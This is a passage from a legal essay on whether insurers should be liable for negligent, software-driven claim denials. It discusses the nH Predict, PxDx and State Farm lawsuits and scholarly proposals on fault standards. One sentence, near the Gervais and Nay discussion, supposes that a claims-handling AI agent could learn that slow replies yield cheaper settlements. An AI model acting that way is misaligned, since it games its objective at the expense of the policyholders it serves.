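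UnitedHealth argued that records from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed because older records would show how the company behaved without the tool. She cited a 2024 report by a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is evidence that the company's decisions changed, but it does not show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

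The judge refused some of the plaintiffs' requests, including those for the tool's source code and the medical guidelines behind it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs' experts may therefore learn more about what managers said and measured than about how the program produces a forecast, but evidence about the managers is probably more useful in a dispute over fault.

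Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might reveal little about the harm a wrongful denial causes. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, describes one measure of their losses as the extra premium that members paid because they did not know how UnitedHealth would use nH Predict. That loss comes from buying the wrong product, and a member who never made a claim could have suffered it.

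The case was still some way from trial in September 2026. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for the later stages. In its answer, filed three days after that hearing, UnitedHealth noted that the court had not certified a class and argued that it should not.

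### Humana and the same tool

Humana's Medicare Advantage members sued in Kentucky in December 2023, also over nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth business supplies to Humana. Their allegations largely match those against UnitedHealth, but they add that Humana refuses to show patients the tool's reports, so patients cannot tell why it stopped paying. One plaintiff, Sharon Merkley, says Humana refused to cover the same care seven times in 30 days, although she kept winning her appeals, and refused five more times after a later hospital stay.

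Humana calls the claims "false" and "sensationalized", according to the nursing home news site McKnight's. An outside review organisation rejected plaintiff Joanne Barrows's appeal at the first stage, and an administrative law judge upheld Humana's decision on the care of another plaintiff, Susan Hagood. Hagood's loss counts somewhat against the allegation that Humana usually pays claims that reach a judge, though the plaintiffs do not say that it always does.

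The judge let four claims continue in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued that August. She did not have to rule on the bad faith claim, because the plaintiffs had conceded at a hearing in April that federal law displaced it. They kept their claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith, which she allowed for the reasons Judge Tunheim had given. She also allowed claims for fraud and for unjust enrichment, the unfair keeping of money at someone else's expense. (One sentence of the opinion calls the unjust enrichment claim preempted, meaning displaced by federal law, but the reasoning and the final order both let it proceed.)

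Judge Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth because it rested on medical payments the plaintiffs said they should have received, and Medicare law determines those payments. In their claim against Humana, the Kentucky plaintiffs instead said they had paid for an individual assessment by medical professionals and got one by a computer, so the court could decide the claim from the contract without working out what care Humana should have covered.

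These claims may bring a court closer to the question of knowledge. In Kentucky, a plaintiff who claims unjust enrichment has to show that the defendant kept the money in bad faith, and the judge described the issue as whether Humana "knowingly violated its contract with insureds". But Humana could know that software was making decisions it had promised to leave to people and still believe that the decisions were right. The *Anderson* test instead concerns what the insurer knew about its reasons for refusing a claim.

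In September 2025 the two sides set out their positions on how to run the case in a *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), before a conference with the judge on 2 October.

### Cigna and PxDx

Cigna's code-matching program, PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), is much simpler than nH Predict. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors reject the claims it flags in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening a patient's file. They rely on a ProPublica investigation. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the investigation found that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. If both figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all of these denials.

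Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the suits rest on a misunderstanding of how and when it uses PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That seems a stretch in ordinary English, since a program that checks codes against fixed criteria follows an algorithm. Cigna has a better point if it means that PxDx is rules-based rather than machine-learned.

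Six patients in plans that Cigna administers sued the company in California in 2023. They brought claims under ERISA for unpaid benefits and for breach of fiduciary duty, the obligation of those who run a plan to act for its members, and a claim under a California law against unfair business practices. They did not bring a bad faith claim. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

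The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not sue over the use of PxDx because it had not reviewed their claims. A Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a distinctive letter and that these three patients had received none, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient who receives a refusal usually cannot check which program, if any, was responsible, and here the insurer held all the records.

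Randall Rentsch received such a letter in 2016, but he said he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge thought the letter had given him enough information to make two of his claims too late. It did not make his claim for breach of fiduciary duty too late, because the shorter time limit for that claim runs from the day a person actually knows of the breach.

All six plaintiffs lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but the judge allowed them to try again.

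Judge Drozd let the fiduciary claim continue for the three patients whose cases he accepted had gone through PxDx. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors operated the system. Judge Drozd rejected that reading because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He thought it conflicted with the plan's plain words and would be an abuse of discretion even under the standard most favourable to Cigna. His ruling is the clearest statement in these cases that a human signature alone does not make a decision human. But he was assuming that the allegations about the 1.2 seconds and the unopened files were true, and he was interpreting a promise in a plan, as the courts were in the Medicare Advantage cases.

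The California claim survived for two of the patients. It relied on a state law that lets only a licensed clinician refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the judge held that ERISA does not override this law because it regulates insurance. Cigna had not raised the separate argument that defeated the patients in *Davila*, that ERISA's remedies exclude any state claim that adds to them. Another insurer could raise it, so employees elsewhere who want to use a similar law can take only limited reassurance from the ruling.

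Courthouse News noted that the ruling did not decide the merits. By September 2025 the parties were exchanging evidence and had filed a *[Proposed] Stipulated Order Regarding Use of Technology Assisted Review* (2025) on using software to help sort the documents.

A federal appeals court has partly revived a class action accusing UnitedHealth of systematically denying claims for mental health and addiction treatment. The law firm AGG, which represents the plaintiffs, describes the decision in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*.

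### State Farm and software for home and car claims

Neither federal bar applies to home or car insurance, or to health insurance that people buy for themselves. Courts are therefore more likely to decide what fault makes an insurer liable for an automated denial when the claim is for a burst pipe than when it is for a nursing home stay.

Policyholders have long objected to the programs that property and car insurers use to value claims, such as Xactimate for repairs and Colossus for injuries. Courts have generally held that using such a program is not bad faith in itself. The policyholder has to show that the insurer used it unreasonably, for instance by treating its figure as final despite evidence in the file that the figure was too low. These rulings help an insurer whose adjuster considered the program's estimate with the other evidence, but they offer less support to one whose program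 refused the claim with no adjuster involved, because in those disputes the program estimated the claim's value and a person made the decision.

*Huskey v. State Farm* concerns delay and extra scrutiny of claims. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued in December 2022, and a second homeowner, Riian Wynn, joined her the following March. They allege that State Farm uses software to separate straightforward claims from possibly fraudulent ones, and that it wrongly puts more Black customers in the second group, where they have to supply more paperwork, deal with claims staff more often and wait longer. The plaintiffs say that such a system can infer race from other information that correlates with it. They also describe a feedback loop, in which closer scrutiny of Black customers uncovers more fraud among them, which appears to justify still closer scrutiny.

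The State Farm plaintiffs sued under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, and have brought no bad faith claim. They allege disparate impact, under which a practice that harms one race more than others can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. They therefore need not prove what anyone at State Farm knew about the software. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the case but let this theory proceed. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) quotes her finding that the plaintiffs had plausibly linked State Farm's policy to "the statistical racial disparities".

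Since then the two sides have argued over what software there is to examine. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* includes a February 2024 order from Magistrate Judge Sunil Harjani. State Farm wanted to limit the first round of discovery to machine learning and artificial intelligence. Harjani thought that was too narrow, because other automated tools might sort claims in the same way. He also observed that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any such tools existed, and that "State Farm did not seem entirely sure." He told the parties to identify the tools before investigating what they did.

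The plaintiffs then sent subpoenas to seven outside companies, including Verisk Analytics, which owns Xactimate. Another magistrate judge put these on hold in April 2024. In January 2025 he granted State Farm a protective order and denied the plaintiffs' request to make it produce more. In February 2026, more than three years after Huskey sued, the parties were still gathering evidence.

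## The case for requiring knowledge or recklessness

Under the stricter standard, a homeowner whose insurer carelessly but sincerely mistook her burst pipe for a slow leak gets the price of her repairs but nothing for losing her lodger. People who defend that result accept that she has suffered a loss, but argue that making insurers pay for it would cost other policyholders more than it gives her, even when a program made the mistake. Most are lawyers who represent companies or writers who work with the insurance industry, though one of their best arguments comes from the legal scholar Alan Sykes.

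### The freedom to refuse a doubtful claim

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Travelers Ins. Co. v. Savio* gives the usual reasoning. The court wanted insurers to have "wide latitude" to investigate claims and resist unfounded ones. It also thought that someone claiming on his own policy depends less on the insurer than someone the insurer is defending in court, because a claimant can submit his own evidence and sue if the insurer refuses to pay. An insurer that neither knows its refusal is unreasonable nor recklessly disregards a valid claim is acting, in the court's words, on a "permissible, albeit mistaken, belief" that it owes nothing.

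Houser (1992), in *Good Faith as a Matter of Law*, calls this the insurer's "right to be wrong". Houser, an Oregon lawyer who defended insurers, argued that they are as obliged to refuse bad claims as to pay good ones. He quoted a warning that if insurers could not dispute claims in good faith, they would close or raise premiums until only the rich could afford cover. One of his examples is Calamity Jane's Gambling Emporium and Saloon in Montana, which an arsonist burned in 1981. A bank with a loan on the building claimed nearly $450,000, although a contractor had put the repairs at $150,000. The insurer repeatedly offered the $207,000 it agreed it owed. The judge dismissed the bad faith claim because the rest was genuinely in dispute. Without that protection, the insurer would have had to choose between paying some $240,000 it doubted it owed and risking punitive damages.

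But the negligence standard would have protected this insurer too, since a reasonable company could have doubted the bank's figure. The harder case is an insurer that sincerely believed its refusal was justified when no reasonable insurer would have refused. Anyone who would exempt that insurer from liability needs a reason to think courts cannot reliably tell its refusal from a reasonable one.

### When courts misjudge a reasonable refusal

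One reason to require knowledge or recklessness comes from Sykes (1996), *"Bad Faith" Breach of Contract by First-Party Insurers*. Sykes argues that courts seemed to find bad faith in genuine and reasonable disputes, so the law might do little about misconduct while raising everyone's premiums. He accepts that the prospect of extra damages can stop insurers from using delay to force low settlements. Tennyson and Warfel, in *First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability*, a 2008 paper for the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), list the kinds of error he described: rulings against insurers that had reasonably suspected fraud or had read their policies strictly.

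Such errors can lead insurers to pay doubtful claims. Suppose an insurer reasonably refuses 1,000 doubtful claims, every claimant sues, and juries wrongly find one refusal in ten unreasonable. If each of those 100 verdicts costs the insurer $50,000, it loses $5 million, or an average of $5,000 per contested claim. It would do better to pay any claim below $5,000, however doubtful. Now suppose claimants must also prove knowledge or recklessness, and juries wrongly find it in one in five of those 100 cases. The average cost falls to $1,000 per contested claim, so the insurer can afford to contest many more of them.

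The benefit is probably smaller, because a jury hostile enough to get the first question wrong may well get the second wrong too. Sykes's own examples include courts that found bad faith in debatable cases even though their test required intent. A stricter standard reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

Tennyson and Warfel add that investigating a claim takes time and that the delay can bring an accusation of bad faith. Heavy liability may therefore discourage the investigations that catch fraud. If the standard is also unclear, insurers may spend too much on procedures meant to avoid disputes, and those working in several states may follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. The NAMIC paper offers some evidence of these effects from car insurance claims. In a later law journal version, *The Law and Economics of First-Party Insurance Bad Faith Liability* (2009), Tennyson and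 Warfel also acknowledge that the prospect of large damages is the strongest deterrent to bad faith.

It is less obvious that the knowledge-or-recklessness standard is clearer, since its first half also depends on what a reasonable insurer would do. But an insurer can at least find out whether its own staff believe the reasons they give, whereas under a negligence standard it has to guess what a jury will think of those reasons. *Common-Sense Construction of Unfair Claims Settlement Statutes*, a 2009 article by Schwartz and Appel, two lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, cites Alabama and Arkansas as proof that strict standards are predictable. Both states had one, and together they produced fewer than a hundred reported appeal decisions on insurers' bad faith in ten years. That is weak evidence, because the number would also be low if policyholders there had given up suing.

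### Damages out of proportion to a mistake

Schwartz and Appel think negligence is a good test for dangerous driving, where carelessness threatens physical harm, but a bad one for decisions about what a contract requires. Most people who carelessly break a contract owe no damages for the distress they cause. Courts made insurers an exception in response to deliberate mistreatment of the kind Gruenberg alleged, and Schwartz and Appel see no reason to extend that exception to clerical slips.

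They cite a Mississippi case from 1986 in which an adjuster's misunderstanding led an insurer to refuse a claim. The insurer offered the right amount as soon as it learned of the mistake, but still had to pay $400,000 in punitive damages. Houser mentions a California jury that awarded $600,000 over a delay in paying $544 for a car repair.

These figures are startling, but the Mississippi award consisted of punitive damages, and a state can accept liability for negligence without allowing punitive damages for it, as South Carolina does. The argument is stronger when applied to the lost rent and distress, which the homeowner in Honolulu could recover without showing that anyone knew the refusal was wrong. Somebody has to bear those losses, and Schwartz and Appel would rather leave some of them with the occasional unlucky policyholder than raise premiums so high that other people can't afford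 insurance.

### Regulators and the chance to correct a mistake

Schwartz and Appel would leave unintended errors to state insurance departments, which can fine an insurer and order it to change its practices. Otherwise, they argue, an insurer may pay twice for the same conduct, once to the state and once to the policyholder. For example, an insurer might reasonably dispute a claim but miss a deadline for sending forms because somebody mistyped a date. It might then have to pay the disputed claim, extra damages and a fine, and also rebuild its claims system. An insurer with $2 billion a year in premiums handles about 540,000 claims, or roughly 1,500 a day, and no amount of training will prevent every slip.

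The argument from regulation is stronger for software than for people. Every state has some version of a model law against unfair claims practices, which Tennyson and Warfel describe. These laws generally apply to conduct that is in conscious disregard of the law or so frequent that it amounts to a general business practice. One adjuster's mistake on one file meets neither condition, but a flaw that makes a program refuse the same kind of valid claim every day could easily be frequent enough. A regulator can also examine the program and order the insurer to fix it for everyone.

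But the regulator first has to hear about the flaw. Tennyson and Warfel observe that insurance departments were historically unlikely to act without many similar complaints, and a customer who receives an ordinary refusal letter may never learn that a program was at fault. A fine also does nothing for her unless the regulator makes the insurer pay her as well.

Schwartz and Appel also want insurers to have a chance to correct honest mistakes without further penalty. The Florida statute they cite gives an insurer 60 days after notice of a violation to pay the damages or correct the violation. They reason that an insurer facing punitive damages for an error has a motive to deny it, and might admit more mistakes if it could correct them cheaply. An insurer that discovers a flaw in its software could use its records to find the affected claims, reassess them and pay.

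An insurer could abuse a right designed for single claims by paying the few customers who send a notice and saying nothing to the thousands who do not know they were affected. But by then it would know that the other refusals were groundless, so even a standard requiring knowledge or recklessness should make it liable for leaving them in place.

### One flaw, thousands of refusals

Schwartz and Appel worried in 2009 that "a computer malfunction or virus" could expose an insurer to substantial damages without any misconduct. The worry is greater if a program helps decide every claim.

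Suppose, again with invented figures, that their insurer handles 540,000 claims a year and its adjusters wrongly refuse 2 percent of them, or 10,800. The reasons vary from file to file, so each policyholder has to prove her own case, and most do not try. If 108 sue and win an average of $20,000 in extra damages, the insurer pays about $2.2 million. It then replaces the adjusters' judgment with a learned system that wrongly refuses only 0.5 percent of claims, or 2,700, all because of one mistake in its design. Now a single set of documents may prove carelessness towards all 2,700 policyholders. If they all join a class action and recover the same average sum, the insurer pays $54 million, 25 times as much as before, even though it has cut its errors by three quarters.

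An insurer that expected this might keep the adjusters, and its customers would face four times as many wrongful denials. This is the most serious argument for applying the stricter standard to software, because that standard would also protect policyholders.

This argument has two weaknesses. The first total is so low mainly because nearly all the adjusters' victims recover nothing beyond the benefit, which is hardly a reason to treat the program's victims the same way. And a negligence standard would make the insurer liable only for design mistakes that a reasonable insurer would have prevented or caught, so an insurer that tested its system properly should win. Sykes's doubt about courts applies here, though, since a jury that has just heard about 2,700 wrongful refusals may find it hard to believe that the testing was adequate.

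The argument also assumes that the program is more accurate than the people it replaces. That may well be true of some systems, but an insurer that relies on the argument ought to produce the error rates.

### What the industry said in 2025 and 2026

Insurers' public objections in this period were mostly to rules requiring human review of denials. Three Florida bills that would have limited the use of AI in claims handling failed in spring 2025. That October, Carrier Management (2025) quoted Gary Sullivan of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which represents home, car and business insurers. He said the American standard of living would "plummet" without tools like AI, because a shrinking share of workers has to support more retirees.

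Hillary Cassel, a Republican legislator and lawyer for policyholders, tried again with a bill that let insurers use AI to process claims and recommend decisions, but required "a qualified human professional" to make any decision to refuse or reduce a claim. WUSF's *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal* (2025) reports that a House subcommittee approved it unanimously in December, over the insurance industry's opposition. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Robert Passmore, also of the insurers' association, told the subcommittee that limits on AI could slow claims and that AI can help reduce errors.

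The following March, Associated Industries of Florida, a general business lobby, opposed the bill, arguing that extra paperwork and manual review would reduce the efficiency AI is meant to provide, according to its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 4, 2026* (2026). The bill died in a Senate committee nine days later, according to the Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

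Insurers and their allies also argued that existing law is enough. In its *Opposition to the Proposed "Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), the InsurTech Coalition objected that the model act would duplicate existing rules and cause confusion. Experts made a similar argument to Florida legislators, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance laws will protect us from AI decision making, experts tell panel*. Cassel asked them which Florida law stops a company from denying a claim based on AI alone.

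These objections are about human review, so they do not directly support a particular standard of fault, though they do share the prediction that legal burdens will slow the adoption of useful tools. But it is awkward to rely on existing law while asking for a standard that excuses carelessness. In Florida, where negligence alone is no longer bad faith, a homeowner whose claim is denied by a badly tested program may have to hope that the regulator acts.

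### Does the rule reward not looking?

If liability depends on what an insurer knows, an insurer that audits its software and finds a flaw seems more likely to be held liable than one that never checks. Defenders of the rule answer that recklessness includes deliberate indifference, from which a jury may infer knowledge under *Anderson*. The American Law Institute likewise considers an insurer at fault if it is reckless "in remaining ignorant" that it has no reasonable basis.

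A policyholder can prove knowledge or recklessness without an admission from the insurer. In one of the Institute's examples, a woman's house collapses and she claims the policy limit of $190,000. The insurer ignores her for 100 days, although a regulation requires an answer within 60. Then, knowing that she is homeless, it offers $97,500, gives no reason for the lower figure and refuses to negotiate. This conduct is enough to expose it to liability. In *Savio*, the injured worker asked for vocational rehabilitation in July 1979, and the dispute did not end until the following May. The court let his suit continue even under the stricter test, because the facts might show that the insurer had disregarded a valid claim.

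So an insurer cannot safely ignore warnings. It can still escape liability if it had no warning and tested its program too little, because a careless person may be unaware of the risk. Defenders of the rule accept this. Idaho's version, quoted in Butler's *bad faith findings in the absence of coverage*, expressly excuses delay that "results from honest mistakes".

That concession is easier to accept when an adjuster denies a claim than when a program does. The Colorado court was protecting an insurer that had considered a claim and wrongly believed it was invalid. When a program denies a claim that nobody has read, no one at the insurer has formed a belief about that claim. The insurer's defence must then be that someone honestly believed the program works, and how much that belief should excuse depends on what that person did to check.

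## The case for liability on unreasonable conduct, with remedies scaled to fault

Under the negligence standard, a court decides the case by examining conduct, here what that person did to check. The older defence of the standard predates claims software and is based on what an insurance customer pays for. A newer one is based on the fact that a program has no beliefs or intentions for a court to examine.

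### What the policyholder paid for

Jay Feinman, a law professor at Rutgers, has made the older argument in several articles. Feinman (2009), in *The Insurance Relationship as Relational Contract and the "Fairly Debatable" Rule*, described an insurance policy as a relational contract, which creates a continuing relationship and makes sense only in light of what each side expects from it. The policyholder is buying security, and the insurer has taken on the job of providing the benefits she reasonably expects, so it should not treat her claim as an opponent's demand.

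Feinman objects to the fairly debatable rule because it lets an insurer press every arguable point against its own customer, as merchants may acceptably do to each other in a dispute. He also rejects the stricter version that Alabama's court adopted in 1982.

The policyholder is at a further disadvantage because, as Feinman (2015) points out in *The Regulation of Insurance Claim Practices*, she pays her premiums first and then has nothing left to withhold. If a builder abandons a job, the customer can hire another and sue for the difference in price, but no insurer will sell cover for a fire that has already happened. A typical homeowner's policy imposes eight duties on the owner after a loss and requires little of the insurer beyond paying within 60 days of an agreement or a judgment and taking part in an appraisal. Claims are also the insurer's largest expense.

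Feinman calls the resulting danger opportunism, which the economist Oliver Williamson defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". Guile sounds deliberate, and the knowledge-or-recklessness standard already covers deliberate misconduct, so why extend liability to insurers that were merely careless?

One reason to base liability on unreasonable conduct is the difficulty of proving what an insurer knew. Henderson, who does not go as far as Feinman, warned that a rule requiring awareness would let insurers feign ignorance and leave policyholders to prove otherwise. The other reason is that a company can benefit from wrongful denials without anyone in it acting dishonestly. National Law Review's *Insurance Companies* reports Feinman's view that insurers can create systems that produce the same results as deliberate bad faith. For example, an insurer that gave its adjusters ten minutes for each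 file and audited only the claims they paid would refuse many valid claims, even if every adjuster were sincere. Feinman acknowledges that how often this happens is disputed. Insurers admit occasional mistakes but deny systematic abuse.

Hawaii's rule follows from this view of the contract. The Hawaii Supreme Court took its test from *Gruenberg*, under which neither party may injure the other's right to the benefits of the agreement. An unreasonable refusal injures that right whatever the insurer was thinking.

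The Hawaii rule still protects insurers in honest disputes. In a case before the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals (2008), policyholder Shimabukuro complained that GEICO had not paid his underinsured motorist limit before arbitration determined the value of his claim. The court found no bad faith because *Best Place* excuses delays based on a reasonable interpretation of the policy.

The objection that damages raise costs for other customers is harder to answer. *The Purposes of Insurance Law Revisited* (Feinman, 2026) describes a tension between seeing insurance as a contract between one policyholder and one company and seeing it as a way for a community to share risk. Defenders of the stricter standard often rely on the second view, since damages for one customer come out of everybody's premiums. But the shared pool exists to pay valid claims, so an insurer that carelessly refuses them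 fails the pool's members, and Feinman's 2009 article counts security for large numbers of people among the reasons for a negligence rule. I think the pool argument bears more on the size of the damages than on whether to award any.

### A program has no state of mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) reach a similar rule without discussing insurance. They note that liability in many areas of law depends on what someone intended or knew. AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company that hands a task to a program might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin compare such programs to agents that act for somebody else and create risks, and they would hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible.

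Ayres and Balkin propose two ways of doing this. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intention and ask whether the company took reasonable care. Where the law holds a person liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, they would hold those who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonableness. Where the law already requires reasonable care or a higher standard, that requirement would stay the same.

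This standard would help the Milwaukee homeowner whose kitchen flooded. She would have to show that her insurer was unreasonable in how it chose, checked or used the system that mistook her burst pipe for a slow leak, but she would no longer need to find a manager who had read the audit.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the law considers a defendant's actual state of mind to protect human liberty and avoid frightening people out of innocent conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood he was making people fear for their safety. Otherwise, Justice Kagan reasoned, people might censor themselves for fear that a court would misjudge them. These concerns don't apply to a program, because it has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened.

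Kagan's worry about courts making mistakes is close to Sykes's worry that juries will misjudge reasonable refusals. An insurer that fears such juries may pay doubtful claims whether a person or a program assesses them. Ayres and Balkin do not address this problem, since their examples are defamation and copyright. The best answer on their behalf is that an insurer worried about its program can send doubtful claims to a person. The threat of liability should then mostly discourage insurers from letting poorly tested programs refuse claims alone.

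A state that adopts their rule for software but keeps *Anderson* for people creates a more awkward problem. If an adjuster in Milwaukee glanced at one blurred photograph and sincerely refused the claim, the insurer would owe only the repair bill. If a program made the same mistake from the same photograph, the insurer could owe the lost rent as well. The insurer might then keep the adjuster even if the program made fewer mistakes. Ayres and Balkin say that "people should not be able to obtain a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one. That principle supports an equal duty, but this arrangement would impose a heavier duty on insurers that use software.

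Feinman's rule avoids the difficulty because it treats adjusters and programs alike. A machine's lack of intentions is therefore a better reason to apply negligence to every claim than to write a special rule for software.

Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. It relies on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies. These experiments have little to do with a program that sorts photographs of pipes, but they could matter for an agent that handles a whole claim and learns on its own that slow replies lead to cheaper settlements.

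*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that people fail others when they delegate caring for them to a machine without human perception or understanding, even if the delegation is reasonable. It proposes strict liability for the resulting harm. Many people who have received an instant refusal would recognise the feeling of being failed in this way. Applied to insurers, though, the rule would make them pay for a program's reasonable mistakes but not for an adjuster's identical ones.

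Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one standard can fit every use of AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a special statute depending on the setting. I think they are right insofar as the case for negligence in insurance has to rest mainly on facts about insurance.

### Careful compared with whom?

If liability depends on reasonable conduct, a jury needs something to compare the program with, and the most obvious choice is a careful adjuster. Jurors can decide whether a competent person with the same photographs would have sent a plumber. The comparison also stops an insurer from lowering its standards by automating.

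*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a negligence test for physical accidents caused by autonomous machines, with the aim of relieving defendants. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences, argued that suppliers are probably strictly liable for these injuries under American product liability law, and that strict liability might delay machines that would save lives. Once a supplier could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person, he would judge the machine's act by the ordinary negligence test. Eventually, he would compare people with machines instead. For an insurer in Wisconsin, where negligence is not enough for the tort, a negligence standard would increase liability.

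Abbott's second step is to raise the standard for everyone once machines are better than people and practical to use. If a car travelling at 40 miles an hour hit a child who ran into the road 150 feet ahead, and a self-driving version of the car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the human driver would be liable even if no person could have braked in time. The law already holds drivers with slow reflexes liable even when they do their best, and Abbott would extend that rule to all human drivers.

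Abbott suggests that the benchmark might be the customary technology in the industry, the average or the safest. In claims handling, custom is a poor guide if most insurers buy from the same few suppliers, because their systems may all have the same flaw. Using the safest system as the benchmark would make an insurer liable for any error that someone else's software would have caught, and no homeowner could prove which system was safest without error rates that companies seldom publish. Abbott would limit liability by requiring the injured person to show that a suitable machine existed and that the defendant could have used it at a reasonable price. He would also make an exception where regulations require a human operator, as some states' rules do for medical denials.

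Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that a purely human benchmark is too low and that there are often too few comparable programs for a benchmark based on programs alone. He would instead call a program negligent if it causes harm more often than all the people and programs doing the same work, taken together.

In a hypothetical year, adjusters decide 800,000 claims and wrongly refuse 2 percent of them, while programs decide 200,000 and wrongly refuse 1 percent. The combined rate is 1.8 percent, so a new program that wrongly refuses 1.5 percent passes, although it is worse than the programs already in use. If programs later decide 800,000 of the million, the combined rate falls to 1.2 percent and the same program fails. The standard therefore becomes stricter as better systems spread, without anyone having to decide which system is best.

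Diamantis's test suits car crashes better than insurance claims. Anyone can count crashes per mile, but a wrongly refused claim looks like a rightly refused one until somebody investigates it. A good average can also hide a high error rate on one kind of case. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a person in general but half as safe on ice, and he would compare the two on ice if the accident happened there. A claims program might likewise make a quarter as many mistakes as adjusters overall and still miss most pipes that burst behind a wall. Under Diamantis's test, a homeowner with such a pipe could lose because the program did well on other people's claims.

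The most useful comparison is probably with a careful insurer, which would know roughly which claims its program handles badly and send those to a person. The careful adjuster remains the minimum standard for each decision, and the care expected of insurers can rise as better machines become affordable. Courts would not need a new standard, since even the *Anderson* test begins with what a reasonable insurer would have done. The disadvantage is expense. A homeowner can show what an adjuster should have noticed with one file and one plumber's testimony, but to show how a careful insurer would have run its system, she may need the kind of internal documents that UnitedHealth has spent months trying not to hand over.

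### Henderson's ladder

Fault can decide how much an insurer owes as well as whether it owes anything, which answers the complaint that damages for distress, or a $400,000 punitive award, are too much for an honest mistake. The idea dates to the early 1900s, when, according to NAMIC, state legislatures began to give policyholders interest and legal expenses if an insurer handled a claim unreasonably. South Carolina's courts already scale damages to fault.

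Henderson, an Arizona law professor, worked out the idea most fully. He complained that courts awarded every kind of tort damages once a wrong was labeled a "tort", when the nature of the wrong should determine the amount. His 1992 article ends with a four-step model statute for first-party claims, which he hoped the national body that drafts uniform state laws would take up.

- **Interest.** If the insurer has not paid in full within 30 days of receiving proof of the loss and a written demand, it owes 12 percent a year from the date of the loss. Nobody has to prove fault. Both numbers stand in brackets, so that each legislature can choose its own.
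- **Legal fees.** The insurer pays the policyholder's reasonable fees if she needed a lawyer and ends up with more than the insurer had offered. This does not depend on fault either.
- **Economic loss.** The insurer owes consequential losses such as the lodger's rent if it had no reasonable basis for refusing and also met one of three conditions. It knew this, it knew this was highly probable, or it was aware of facts that would have put a reasonable insurer on notice. A fairly debatable claim never qualifies.
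- **Punitive damages.** These require clear and convincing evidence of an evil motive or of a general practice of refusing claims in bad faith. The limit is $250,000 or twice the policy benefit and economic loss together, whichever is greater.

Henderson excluded damages for distress altogether. He reasoned that nearly everyone whose claim fails is upset, so policyholders could seek these damages in almost every case, and much of the money would go to lawyers. He thought policyholders would get more peace of mind from knowing that the insurer would have to pay their legal bills.

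Henderson also rejected consequential damages for plain negligence, and here he disagrees with Feinman. He feared that juries would second-guess insurers whenever a refusal turned out to be wrong, and that companies would pay tort damages on evidence that made carelessness barely more likely than not. He proposed interest and fees without fault instead, which compensate the policyholder for the most common losses without a dispute over who was careless.

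The third condition for economic loss still comes close to negligence, and its wording is ambiguous when software handles claims. Henderson's article describes an insurer with the relevant facts in its "possession", while his model statute requires the insurer to be "aware" of them. The difference hardly mattered in 1992, because someone had generally handled any report in the file. Now a plumber's report that a homeowner uploads to a claims system may sit there without any person having opened it. The insurer possesses the report, but whether it is aware of the contents depends on whether a court counts information stored on its computers. A legislature adopting the model today would do better to write "possesses".

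The step for punitive damages needs more thought too. Henderson allowed them for a general practice because he reasoned that an insurer that keeps refusing good claims must have an evil motive, or might as well have one. A program can repeat a refusal thousands of times without any motive. The statute would still require bad faith first, so an insurer with no warning would be safe from them. Once it had notice, each customer could sue separately. In the earlier example, a single design mistake harmed 2,700 people, so awards at the limit of $250,000 each would total $675 million. Henderson accepted multiple awards as a proper punishment for sharp practice, but he was not thinking of a defect that an insurer might be slow to repair.

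He also hoped that a uniform statute regulating insurance might escape ERISA preemption and so protect people insured through their jobs. The Supreme Court's decision in *Davila* twelve years later makes that unlikely.

### A $10,000 claim under four statutes

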